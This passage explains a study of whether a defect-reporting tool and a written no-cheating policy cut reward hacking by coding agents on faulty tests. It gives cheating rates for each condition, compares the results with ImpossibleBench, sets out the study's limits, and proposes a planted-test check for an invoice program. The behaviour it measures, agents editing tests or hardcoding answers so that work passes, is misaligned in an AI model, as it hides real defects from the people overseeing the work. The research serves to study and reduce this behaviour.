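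An agent given a faulty test has a reason to cheat, since honest work will fail it. The agent may also be the first to notice the fault. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether giving agents a way to report the problem would reduce cheating. The study used the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests, on which agents had cheated more often than on clear problems.

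Eight models tried each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. In some runs, the agent had a tool for reporting suspected defects. In some, a written policy prohibited editing the tests and hardcoding answers. Gomez counted either act as cheating, even if the finished program was correct.

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the instructions | 16.9% |
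| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5%, compared with 50.6%), so they weren't using reports as an excuse to give up. ImpossibleBench found a similar effect in 2025. Letting models stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

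The agents filed 154 reports and named the real defect in 153 of them. But Gomez offered the reporting tool only on problems that had a defect, so the study can't show how often agents would blame a correct test for their own mistake.

The effect of the tool itself is also uncertain. Its instructions told agents that reporting is always better than gaming the tests, and that statement may account for part of the effect. Gomez used only nine problems, and their cheating rates without either measure ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated, so the 23.6% is too high for models in general. In 70 of the 193 runs counted as cheating across the four main conditions, the agent had changed a test file but submitted a correct program, and some of those edits may have been repairs.

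A reporting tool takes little enough effort to be worth trying despite these doubts. For the invoice program, it could be a file where the agent names the test it disputes and the sentence of the specification that the test contradicts. The owner can try it by planting two tests, one that wrongly requires $95 for a $120 order and one that correctly requires $100 for a $100 order. In a useful report, the agent disputes only the $95 test. If the agent has misread the discount and disputes the $100 test instead, the owner can learn of the misreading from the report before any customer pays the wrong amount.
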